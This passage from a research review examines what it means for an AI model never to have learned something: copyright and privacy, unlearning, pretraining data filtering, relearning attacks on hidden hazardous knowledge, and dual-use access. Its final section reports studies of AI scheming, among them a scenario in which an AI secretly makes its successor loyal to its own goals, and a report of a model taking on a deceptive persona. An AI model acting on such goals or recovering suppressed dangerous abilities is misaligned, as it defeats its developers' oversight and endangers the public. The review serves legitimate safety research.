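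The practical problems are bigger. Cohen considers it feasible, though expensive, to assemble tens of thousands of items that meet the condition, but hopeless to do the same for the pretraining corpus of a large model. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen suggests resolving disputes without that check, by making the company pay if the copied work appeared too often in its training data.

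The clean room compares the real model with a model drawn from A(scrub(D, c)), so its reference is still retraining. Dispersion remains a problem because someone has to trace everything that stems from c. Inferability is no longer a problem, because a model that produces the same picture after training only on the scrubbed corpus has created it independently.

### A style is not a work

None of this protects the painter's style. Vyas and colleagues say that C stands for a single work rather than an artist's collected works, because copyright protects a particular expression, not a style or an idea. A generator could meet either definition and still imitate her whenever a user asked.

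*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) describes the dispute over whether this is a gap in the law. Critics point out that buyers often pay for style, and that a generator can replace an artist without copying any one picture. Defenders reply that a right over style would be hard to define and would give the first artist in a genre control over those who followed.

Liang and Lu propose that an output infringes on a work if the generator could not have produced it without that work in its corpus. They treat works as points in space, and in their simplest example the generator can produce anything that lies between works in its corpus. If all pictures lie on a line, with other people's between 0 and 10 and three of the painter's at 13, 14 and 15, the generator can produce a picture at 12. It still can if we remove any one of hers, so the picture infringes on none of them.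 If we remove all three, it can produce nothing beyond 10. As with the thousand documents about a hazardous technique, the output depends on the group but not on any single member.

Liang and Lu extend their definition to collections for such cases. *DCS* (2026), a proposal for detecting infringement, similarly allows the omitted item to be a concept. In both, someone must decide what belongs to the collection or the concept, as with the concept set. Liang and Lu also prove that if new works rarely differ much from existing ones, dependence on any single work nearly disappears as the corpus grows. It can persist in fields with frequent breakthroughs.

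### Learning a style from a dozen paintings

*Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an image generator trained without paintings can imitate a painter. The researchers trained a generator almost entirely on photographs. They started with a large collection of photographs and removed those with captions that mentioned art, then those that an image-matching model associated with art, which left 9.11 million pictures. One of the researchers looked through 10,000 of them and found 71 with some kind of art, mostly sculptures and logos, and no paintings. By their estimate, about a third of the training pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a well-known generator, contain art. They also replaced the usual software for reading prompts, which had learned from pictures as well as text, with a model trained only on text. That text may have included descriptions of Cubism, but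 the model was never trained on a Cubist picture.

They then chose 17 artists and fine-tuned a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on 9 to 50 paintings by each. In a study, 42 participants saw three real paintings by an artist and chose which of two other pictures matched the style better. Participants chose the adapted model's picture over one from Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name 76.2% of the time. That comparison favours the adapted model, because it had just trained on hand-picked examples. In a fairer comparison, Stable Diffusion had the same kind of adapter and both models restyled existing pictures. The two did about equally well. Against real paintings, participants picked the adapted model's pictures 17.5% of the time and pictures from Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name 11.1% of the time.

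Earlier exposure to art helped in one test. StyleAligned is a method that borrows the style of a reference picture without further training. When StyleAligned was used with Stable Diffusion, the adapted model won against it only 31.5% of the time. When StyleAligned was used with the photograph model, its score on an automatic measure of style fell from 0.47 to 0.22.

The painter Alan Kenny let the researchers train an adapter on 11 of his works. He found the compositions weak but recognized his own way of shading landscapes and shapes, and said people who knew his work would spot it too. He called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time".

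So a model can learn a style without having been trained on other art, but this experiment does not show that it can produce a particular artist's style without training on any of that artist's work. Before adapting the photograph model, the researchers searched for an input that would make it produce images in Van Gogh's style, and failed. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) reports a system that developed painting styles without any human art, but these were new styles rather than a chosen artist's.

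Leaving a painter's pictures out of pretraining may well keep a generator from learning her style, at least if nobody else paints like her. But anyone with a dozen of her pictures and access to the weights could put the style back. That so few pictures can be enough is one more reason not to rely on a nearly complete deletion. If a developer misses 1% of her 2,000 pictures, 20 remain, about as many as Ren and colleagues used for a typical artist. However, those 20 will have much less effect among billions of other pictures than in a dedicated round of fine-tuning.

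### A diagnosis from other people's records

Comparison with a model that had no access works differently for personal facts, partly because those facts are short. Suppose a model without a woman's medical record gives even odds that she has a certain illness, while a model trained on her record says "yes" with certainty. The second model is only 1 bit from the first. Vyas and colleagues note that a few bits are unlikely to amount to a copyright violation but can be a serious violation of privacy. A value of k that protects a novel could therefore leave every yes-or-no fact in a medical file unprotected.

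Even k = 0 may not protect her, because a retrained model can still predict things about her from similar people, just as it could predict patient 17's blood pressure. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a user gives such a model some information about a person, perhaps her age and address, and it reveals her health condition. Suppose the retrained model gives the illness a probability of 70%, and the original model, trained with her record, gave it 71%. The original model was then only 0.02 bits from one without access, so it almost met the definition before anyone deleted her record.

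Reaching the same result independently is a defence in copyright, but it does little for a woman whose employer learns by inference that she is ill. Bogen and colleagues report that California's privacy regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone. But if she objected only to the use of her records without her consent, and the other patients agreed to the use of theirs, retraining the model without her records has dealt with her complaint.

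### What a person who asks to be forgotten is owed

*Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) distinguishes three things that a request to forget might mean. The model might never have known the fact, or have forgotten it so completely that it is as if it never had. It might have forgotten the fact but kept traces of it. Or it might still know the fact but not act on it. The paper matches the first with retraining, the second with methods that approximate retraining using less computation, and the third with filters and other forms of suppression.

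Aslam and colleagues base their argument for the strongest kind on the principle that people can be obliged to do only what they are able to do. We cannot demand that a friend completely forget something embarrassing we did, because human memory doesn't allow it. But a developer can retrain a model, so demanding that a model completely forget something may be legitimate. Stability AI removed explicit pictures from the training data and trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 from scratch, but it left in the work of artists who had objected. Aslam and colleagues take this as evidence that the company could have met the artists' demand and chose not to.

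They also argue that suppression can be inadequate even if it never fails. If a state secretly records where its citizens go, the complaint is that it should not have the records, and a perfectly reliable promise never to use them does not address that.

Both arguments are convincing for records that a developer took without permission. But being able to retrain does not by itself oblige a developer to do so. One training run can exclude a whole category of pictures, whereas a separate run for every person who asks would be extremely expensive. Aslam and colleagues allow for this by asking developers who choose a weaker method to explain why the cost of a stronger one outweighs the person's claim. A reasonable compromise would be to suppress the information immediately and leave the person's records out of the next model.

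Aslam and colleagues describe a different case, that of Dorian, a man with an unusual name. Anonymous posts falsely accused him of fraud. The posts are gone from the web, but a language model learned them and now repeats the accusation even in answers to unrelated questions. He wants the accusation removed from the model without losing its information about his business and his gardening. Retraining without the posts would suit him well. Because the accusation is false and appeared nowhere else, the retrained model would never have been trained on it and would have no basis in the remaining data for producing it.

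Aslam and colleagues say that a system knows something if it has encoded it in a way that lets it reproduce the fact or act on it. By that standard, a retrained model that can work out the diagnosis of the woman with the illness arguably still knows it, or at least knows enough to do the same harm. So even the strongest kind of forgetting leaves her exposed. For such inferences, Bogen and colleagues suggest suppression, which Aslam and colleagues rank as the weakest kind. But a filter that blocks questions about her health has to recognize her, so the company may need to keep some of the information she asked it to delete.

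## Judging by what the model can do

A government worried about the pathogen cares less about a model's training records than about whether the model could help someone carry out the dangerous technique. Under the capability criterion, a model counts as not having learned X if, under a stated amount of elicitation, it does no better on X than a stated baseline. Elicitation is the effort someone spends to bring out what a model can do, through prompting, further training or tools such as web search. In symbols, a model M passes if

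max over e in E of score(M, e) ≤ b

where E is the set of elicitation methods that the tester allows, score(M, e) is the model's result on a test of X after method e, and b is the baseline. The formula takes the maximum because a person who wants the technique will use whichever method works best.

This definition doesn't mention training data, so it needs no forget set. It does require someone to choose the test, the elicitation method and the baseline, and the same model can pass with one choice and fail with another.

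### Choosing a baseline

Chance is the simplest baseline. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing about the subject should be right 25% of the time, but it can score higher if the options hint at the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer got 46% of the biology questions in WMDP right. They dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together. Testers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable one as its choice.

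Results near chance are easy to misread. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic that removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a training corpus. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because they measure from chance:

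(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, but the unfiltered model did only slightly better than guessing.

A filtered model, trained without the relevant documents, is a fairer baseline when knowledge of neighbouring subjects helps with the test. Anyone who has learned ordinary biology can rule out some wrong answers about pathogens, and it would be odd to require a model to do worse. But this baseline again requires choosing a forget set and retraining, and the filtered model may still be able to infer the technique.

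The baseline can also be a smaller model. A developer might promise that a large model is no better at medicine than an ordinary one trained with a thousandth of the compute. Ordinary small models are cheap to train, and nobody has to draw up a list of documents for them. The promise is reassuring only if people agree that the small model is harmless in that subject.

Testers come closest to measuring the harm itself when they compare what people with some scientific training, but without the relevant knowledge, achieve with the model's help and what similar people achieve with only books and a search engine. Such studies are slow and expensive, and testers could not let anyone finish making a real weapon. Multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute. O'Brien and colleagues point out that real biological risk may depend on interpreting images and using tools, which WMDP does not test.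 A model could fail every factual question and still help a novice by analyzing a photograph of a failed experiment and suggesting what went wrong.

### Keeping medicine out of a model

Rathi and Radford's medical filtering experiment is the most detailed use of a smaller model as the baseline. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, on educational web pages. At each size, they compared an ordinary model with models trained without medical documents or without medical tokens.

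The ordinary models' loss on medical articles fell steadily as training compute grew. Rathi and Radford fitted a line to these results, with loss and compute both on logarithmic scales. From the line they could read off how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as a given filtered model. The compute slowdown is then

slowdown = C_filtered / C_ordinary

where C_filtered is the compute spent on the filtered model and C_ordinary is the compute at which an ordinary model has the same medical loss.

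Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times more compute lowers an ordinary model's medical loss by 10%, and that the largest ordinary model has a loss of 2.5. A filtered model of the same size has a slowdown of about 30 if its loss is 2.92, and about 7,000 if its loss is 3.75. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a moderate difference in loss can correspond to a very large difference in compute.

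The figures given earlier for the models with 1.8 billion weights are slowdowns of this kind: about 30 for removing documents and over 7,000 for replacing medical tokens with a placeholder. Both grew with model size because the filtered models gained less medical ability from each increase in compute than the ordinary ones did. The exact value of 7,000 is uncertain. If training text grew in proportion to model size, as is usual in such experiments, the largest ordinary model used only about 900 times the compute of the smallest, so a slowdown of 7,000 depends on extending the fitted line well below the smallest model trained.

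The two methods differ largely because medical text is scattered across many documents. About 77% of the documents contained some medical tokens, but the document classifier flagged only 18% as medical. Deleting the flagged documents left a lot of medical text in the corpus. It also removed a lot of harmless text, since about half of the tokens in those documents weren't medical.

Filtering changes loss most directly, so Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models exams. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Chance is effectively the lowest score, and the exams separated the two kinds of filtering much less clearly than loss did. The models' free answers to health questions were more revealing. A language model judged the token-filtered models correct about a tenth as often as the ordinary model. One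 token-filtered model blamed botulism, a form of food poisoning, on bullying, peer pressure and social media. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on scores in subjects further from medicine.

Filtering worked best when it started early. Delaying it until 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective. Even a small increase in the classifier's error rate also made filtering noticeably less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well.

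### Larger models and other hazards

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, almost four times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest, and on knowledge closer to the real concern. On the WMDP questions without visible options, their filtered models did no better than chance, with no apparent loss of general knowledge. When the options were shown, filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking, which further trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text.

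This result is much stronger than Chen and colleagues', but the two experiments are hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it got over half of the standard WMDP biology questions right, so filtering could lower its score by more than it could lower a score of 33.7%. They also filtered for one subject and deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Chen and colleagues covered several kinds of weapon and chose a threshold that did not significantly reduce performance on harmless tests.

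A filter's accuracy on labelled documents is a weak guide to what the trained model will be able to do. One of Chen and colleagues' classifiers did best at recognizing harmful documents in a set of artificial examples. But when they added it as a second step in the filter, the resulting model was, to their surprise, slightly better at the weapons questions than a model trained with no filtering. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

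Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, applied the method to biology itself. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as other language models learn from text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and their score was the correlation between these predictions and laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest models, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, both scores rose by about 0.23. Much of the effect on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses, so the filter worked less evenly than the average suggests.

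Maiwald and colleagues cite similar results by Roland and colleagues for language models with up to 5 billion weights. But in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found no such trend when they removed medical documents from the training data of models with 113 million to about 1 billion weights. Filtering raised the models' loss on the answers to medical questions by about the same amount at every size. There is little evidence for commercial models, which are far larger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, and lists whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an open question. Rathi and Radford think the trend they found could even reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

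According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the corpus, whereas being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any part.

### The cost of relearning

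A model with hidden knowledge of a subject can get the same test score as a model that never learned it. To tell them apart, testers often train both on the subject and measure how much data or compute each needs to reach a given score. The model with hidden knowledge should need less.

In a hypothetical example, one model learned the hazardous technique and its developer then trained it to hide this, while a second model was trained on a filtered corpus. Both start at 25% on a four-option test and could eventually reach 75%. The hiding model closes half of the remaining distance to 75% with every 1,000 training examples, while the filtered model needs 20,000 examples to close half.

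| Training examples | Hiding model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 27% |
| 3,000 | 69% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 40% |
| 66,000 | 75% | 70% |

During relearning, the hiding model reaches 70% after about 3,300 examples and the filtered model after about 66,000, twenty times as many. Judging whether 3,300 examples is few or many requires the filtered model's curve for comparison.

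Real curves often have this shape. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal activations on unwanted text. The RMU model's medical loss started far higher than the filtered models' but fell sharply within a few steps of further training. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many medical tokens as the RMU model to match an ordinary model's loss, while the model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

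O'Brien and colleagues got a similar result with unrelated training text. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, models with circuit breaking recovered their knowledge of the hazardous biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This recovery is strong evidence that the knowledge had been hidden, because the models could hardly have learned the answers from the articles. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a benchmark. Its relearning texts range from related subjects to meaningless filler, and none contains the information needed to answer the test questions.

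### Recovering facts from other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that ordinary relearning tests have no reliable baseline, because the tester rarely has a filtered model to compare with. The training examples may also teach the very facts that the test is supposed to detect. Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not have been predictably different. In symbols,

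I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the original model's weights, U is the unlearning procedure and Y is the answer. I is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other.

Nobody can compute directly whether a large model still contains the facts it was meant to unlearn, so researchers test this indirectly. They collect facts that do not imply one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining can't teach the model the facts used in the test, but it can undo a general suppression of them.

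For each of three common unlearning methods applied to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, retraining brought accuracy on the remaining facts back to at least 88% of what the original model got after the same retraining, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts. The percentage is measured from zero rather than from chance, which overstates the recovery somewhat, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

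For comparison, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned a set of randomly invented birth years and trained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the others was at most 31.2%, which is the baseline for real ignorance in their test. This is a little above the 25% expected by chance, perhaps because they reported the best of many runs. When they taught a model these birth years and then tried to remove them, two of the three unlearning methods worked much better than they had on facts from pretraining. Recently taught facts may be easier to remove, so experiments that rely on them can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is.

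Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test has gaps. If each fact were hidden in a different part of a model's weights, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The method also suits facts better than skills. It is hard to divide programming, for instance, into parts where learning one does not help with the others, and the same is probably true of the laboratory skills behind a hazardous technique.

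### Unlearning followed by distillation

A developer can make a hidden ability much harder to recover through distillation, which means training a new network to imitate the old one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, introduced earlier for its experiment on matching a filtered model's outputs, also proposes distillation as a practical method. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method to stop the model showing the unwanted ability, then trains a student network with random starting weights to reproduce that model's outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports tests with small models in which the unwanted ability was either Korean or multiplication and division. The students relearned the ability far more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. They were less resistant to relearning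 when the initial unlearning had been poor.

The researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then repairing them by distillation, instead of starting from scratch. Adding more noise made the model more resistant to relearning but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

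Nobody sorts the text used for distillation, so it can include Korean documents, on which the student learns to copy the unlearned model's bad predictions. Even after this exposure, the student may be about as hard to teach Korean as a model that never encountered it. It would then count as never having learned Korean, or nearly so, under a definition based on how hard Korean is to relearn, but not under one based on exposure.

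### A model that is harder to teach than an ignorant one

Slow relearning is not always a sign of ignorance, even if hidden knowledge makes relearning fast. Glarou and Jaggi provide a counterexample. In some of their runs on filtered text, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that used some of the removed documents to raise the model's loss on medical text.

They then measured how many tokens of medical articles each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such articles. At the largest size, the model trained only on filtered text needed about 100,000 tokens. A model trained with medical tokens hidden needed 230,000, and the model with the extra steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as filtering alone. But this last model had trained on medical documents throughout, in the opposite direction from usual. Its weights ended up in a state from which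 medicine was hard to learn, and "never learned medicine" describes that state poorly.

A tester could respond by requiring that the model need about as much training to relearn the ability as the filtered model needs to learn it, not much less or much more. That would catch this case, but it would also fail a model for being more resistant to misuse, which makes little sense for a developer who wants to keep people from using the ability.

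These numbers are also a reason to doubt the measure itself. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of one novel, which is hardly enough text to learn medicine from. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a model trained on journal articles can probably match its loss on such articles partly by learning how they are written. On answers to medical exam questions, the gap between the methods was smaller after longer fine-tuning, and the model with the extra steps ended up level with the one trained with hidden tokens. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on before.

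A model can learn some concepts from so few examples that the relearning test can't show whether it already had them. In *Opt-In Art*, a generator trained on photographs needed only a dozen or so paintings to imitate an artist. A generator that had already learned the artist's style but suppressed it could hardly have needed many fewer.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when the fact appears in its prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that this undermines unlearning as a way to control what models do. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. If a user writes that a "tiger" is a big striped cat, the model can answer questions about tigers because it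 still has the concepts in the definition. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" as well, and the model would no longer understand zebras.

Shumailov and colleagues stress that retraining without the data doesn't help, since their imagined model already contains no more information about tigers than one that never trained on them. They expect the same problem with weapons and school chemistry, and conclude that developers will also need to filter users' questions and models' answers.

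Their paper reports no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues tested one part of its argument. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the matching abstract in each prompt. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking kept models from doing so, because it disrupts their processing of such text wherever the text comes from. When the researchers combined the abstracts with further training on the subject, none of the defences worked.

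Whether a filtered model that passes this open-book test has failed the capability criterion depends on the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues wrote the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them after reading the abstract, so the model adds little to what a person could do with the same page. It would add much more if it could turn two hundred papers into a working method that would take a novice months to find, but questions about a single abstract can't measure that ability.

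A model can also derive the missing knowledge by reasoning, which a test that requires immediate answers will miss. The filtered models in these experiments were small and had little ability to reason at length, whereas the leading models of 2026 can work on a problem for hours. Nobody has published a test of what a model that strong could work out if it were trained with the same gaps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists the broader question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data as unanswered.

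### Methods that nobody has tried

No number of failed attempts to elicit an ability can show that a model lacks it, since one successful method would be enough to show that the model has it. O'Brien and colleagues say that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst that could happen, and that other forms of tampering would probably bring out more. A claim that a model "cannot" do something therefore has to specify the methods and amount of effort used, and it may stop being true when someone invents a better method.

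The criterion also needs an upper limit on elicitation, because anyone with enough data and compute can teach a model anything. A realistic limit would be what a plausible attacker can afford. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model's performance on viral proteins with about $80 of computing time. They estimate that one of the further training runs by O'Brien and colleagues, which used 305 million tokens, would cost about $50. If computing time were the only obstacle, filtering would offer little protection.

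O'Brien and colleagues reply that good training data may be harder to get than compute. They report that creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, even though these are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. A group would need experts to assemble a training set about a real weapon, and those experts might not need the model's help. The argument is weaker when the data are public, as many biological sequences are. So a claim about how hard a concept is to relearn should state the data and expertise required as well as the number of training steps.

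### Ability and history

Models with very different training histories can meet the same criterion for never having learned a concept. Rathi and Radford did not give their exams to the smaller models because even those trained on all the medical text were too weak to show a useful difference. By the capability criterion with chance as the baseline, those models never learned medicine, although they had trained on every medical page in the corpus. Triantafillou and colleagues' distinction between training and learning helps explain this result. A low score therefore doesn't show what was in the corpus.

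People who defend the criterion can accept all this. Their concern is the risk to a pathogen's potential victims, which depends on how much a model helps someone make the pathogen more dangerous, regardless of whether the model trained on the relevant papers. Deeb and Roger, who try to detect whether information remains in the weights, concede that safety may require only that it be hard enough to reach. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* similarly defines its forget set as a collection of examples that show the unwanted ability, which need not come from the model's training corpus.

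A model's training history is still useful as evidence. Suppose two models fail every test of the hazardous technique, but one was trained on a filtered corpus and the other was trained on everything and then put through unlearning. The filtered model is probably safer, because an untried method may recover something from the other. Someone who judges models by what they can do can accept this as a prediction about ability, which better measurements could overturn. Measurements did overturn it for the distilled students and for Glarou and Jaggi's models. The unwanted material had partly shaped the weights of all these models, yet the best students were about as hard to teach as a filtered model, and Glarou and Jaggi's models were harder.

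## What safety goals require of the definition

A developer may have two reasons to want a model that never learned something dangerous. One is that people might use the model to do harm, as with the pathogen, so the developer has to limit what the model can do for someone who wants its help. The other is that the model might itself behave badly, for instance by deceiving its users, so the developer has to change what the model tends to do without being asked.

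### Two models and an attacker

A capable model retrained without any papers on the hazardous technique may still work out the technique for an attacker from the other biology in its training data. Making a model match the retrained one is therefore not enough to prevent misuse.

Now suppose that a developer leaves the papers in, then treats the model so that no attacker, using any method possible with the resources they have, can get more from it than from a library. This model is safe even though it trained on everything, so matching a retrained model is not necessary for safety either. The best of the distilled students described earlier came close to this, though only for Korean and arithmetic.

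Requiring a match with retrained models can even rule out a safer model. If 30% of retrained models can describe the crucial step of the technique, a method that lowers that figure to 2% fails the test of statistical closeness described earlier.

It is uncertain how often a retrained model would work out a deleted technique. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, treat the possibility as a basic limit on what unlearning can do for safety. They distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A model that has lost a set of security exploits might rebuild them from basic programming concepts, and one that has lost a route for making a chemical might find another that starts from different materials. Barez and colleagues offer these as possibilities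 and do not test them with experiments. Even if they are right, deleting the papers that describe a technique helps somewhat, because a long derivation usually takes many written steps, and a company that runs the model can watch for those steps.

Whether an attacker can make a model use what it learned also depends on his access. If a company keeps the weights private, he can only send prompts, and the company can check the prompts and the answers, though Rathi and Radford note that people have bypassed such checks with few resources. If the weights are public, he can train the model further. A model that only matches the outputs of one that never learned the removed skill may then relearn that skill faster than the other model would learn it, as in the experiments in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Matching outputs may therefore be enough when the weights are private but not when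 they are public.

### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Some knowledge is dangerous only when certain people have it. Barez and colleagues give the example of software vulnerabilities, which security professionals have to know about in detail. The developer wants a model that helps these professionals but not criminals. A model can't both have this knowledge and lack it, so no definition of "never learned it" describes what the developer wants.

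*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this goal. Kale and Harris started with requests and the harmful answers GPT-3.5 had written to them. GPT-5 labeled each request with a concept that also has harmless uses, such as cybersecurity or social engineering, then wrote a harmless question and answer about the same concept, of similar length and structure. This produced 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts. Kale and Harris fine-tuned four models on both halves of the pairs, then used four unlearning methods to remove the harmful half. Their main score is the average helpfulness of a model's answers to the harmless questions minus the average harmfulness of its answers to the harmful ones.

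All four methods scored well below a reference model fine-tuned only on the harmless half. Gradient ascent, combined with ordinary training on the harmless answers, removed nearly everything. When Llama-3.1-8B continued texts from their opening words, the overlap with the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.69 to 0.02 for harmful texts and from 0.75 to 0.05 for harmless ones.

The reference model in this experiment had presumably read a lot about cybersecurity in pretraining. It lacked only training on these harmful answers, so the benchmark mostly measures how a model responds to a request rather than what it knows. Kale and Harris also left out narrow and plainly malicious subjects, such as explicit bioterrorism, so the results may not carry over to the pathogen. In their data, the wording of a question reveals its purpose, but a real attacker can word his request as a student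 would, and then the model cannot tell them apart. Barez and colleagues conclude that dual-use knowledge needs access controls. A developer could, for example, give the public a filtered model and let approved laboratories use an unfiltered one.

A stricter policy would give each model only the knowledge its job requires. A bank's customer-service model, for example, does not need virology. The developer writes a list W of what to include in training, rather than deleting a forget set from the corpus, and the reference model is a draw from A(W). The developer then does not have to find every fragment of every dangerous subject, and the model may also lack abilities whose dangers nobody had anticipated.

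Models need a lot of varied text to become fluent, and W may contain fragments of the concept, as GPT-2's English corpus contained French. Fine-tuning a general model for one narrow job does not solve this problem, because the model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining. Limiting scope also helps least with general-purpose chatbots and biology assistants, where misuse is the greatest worry.

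### Whether a model must know a danger to refuse it

One objection to filtering is that a model cannot recognize a danger it has never learned about, and so cannot refuse to help with it. Research on toxic language supports this. Rathi and Radford cite studies by Longpre, Maini and others in which it was harder to teach models trained on less toxic text to respond properly to toxic requests.

Rathi and Radford tested the objection on their medical models. They further trained the chat versions of their largest models to refuse common health questions while answering everyday requests normally, then tried new questions of both kinds. The model trained with placeholders in place of medical words refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no noticeable increase in refusals of everyday requests. The model whose training text included medical words, but which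 was never trained to predict them, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained without medical documents refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford think their result is compatible with the earlier ones. To refuse medical questions, a filtered model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Toxic language mostly consists of ordinary words, so a model needs examples to learn which uses are toxic. If this is correct, filtering should not prevent a model from refusing questions about a pathogen, which has its own vocabulary, but it might prevent refusals of questions about manipulating people, a topic discussed in ordinary words.

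The same explanation suggests a weakness. The everyday requests in the test were about familiar things, so a model that refuses anything unfamiliar could also have passed. Filtered models also had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train one to summarize a neurology paper that a user pastes in but refuse a paper on infectious disease. A filtered model still needs to refuse some requests about subjects it never learned, because it can use knowledge that someone puts in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found.

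Models also need dangerous knowledge for tasks other than refusing. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may fail to notice and avoid them in new situations. A programming assistant might then write unsafe code. A company can partly address this with a separate classifier that has learned about the danger and only flags requests or code. But if the weights are public, users can run the model without the classifier.

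### Whether stories about bad AI make bad AI

For the second goal, some researchers want models that have never learned to misbehave. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, proposed that writing about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, may itself cause misalignment. A language model learns to continue text in ways that resemble its training data. If most of the AI systems in those data scheme against people, a model told that it is an AI may continue the text as a scheming AI would.

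The Transformer news article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes evidence that models can pick up behaviour from descriptions. Researchers fine-tuned a model on statements that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Anthropic reported that during training its Claude 4 model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from an earlier experiment, probably because it had trained on published transcripts of that experiment. Turner himself still called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks pretraining has a minor influence on a model's alignment and later training matters much more.

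*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis by training four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. One corpus was unfiltered. Another excluded documents that mentioned AI companies, AI terms or fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This filter removed 9.3% of the main corpus, and repeated copies of other documents filled the gap. The remaining two corpora were unfiltered, with about 1% added text written by other AI models. The added text described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations in one corpus and behaving well in the other.

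The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held out the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the researchers had also trained the models to chat and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

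| Corpus | Covered scenarios | Held-out scenarios | Covered scenarios, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| With text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| With text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

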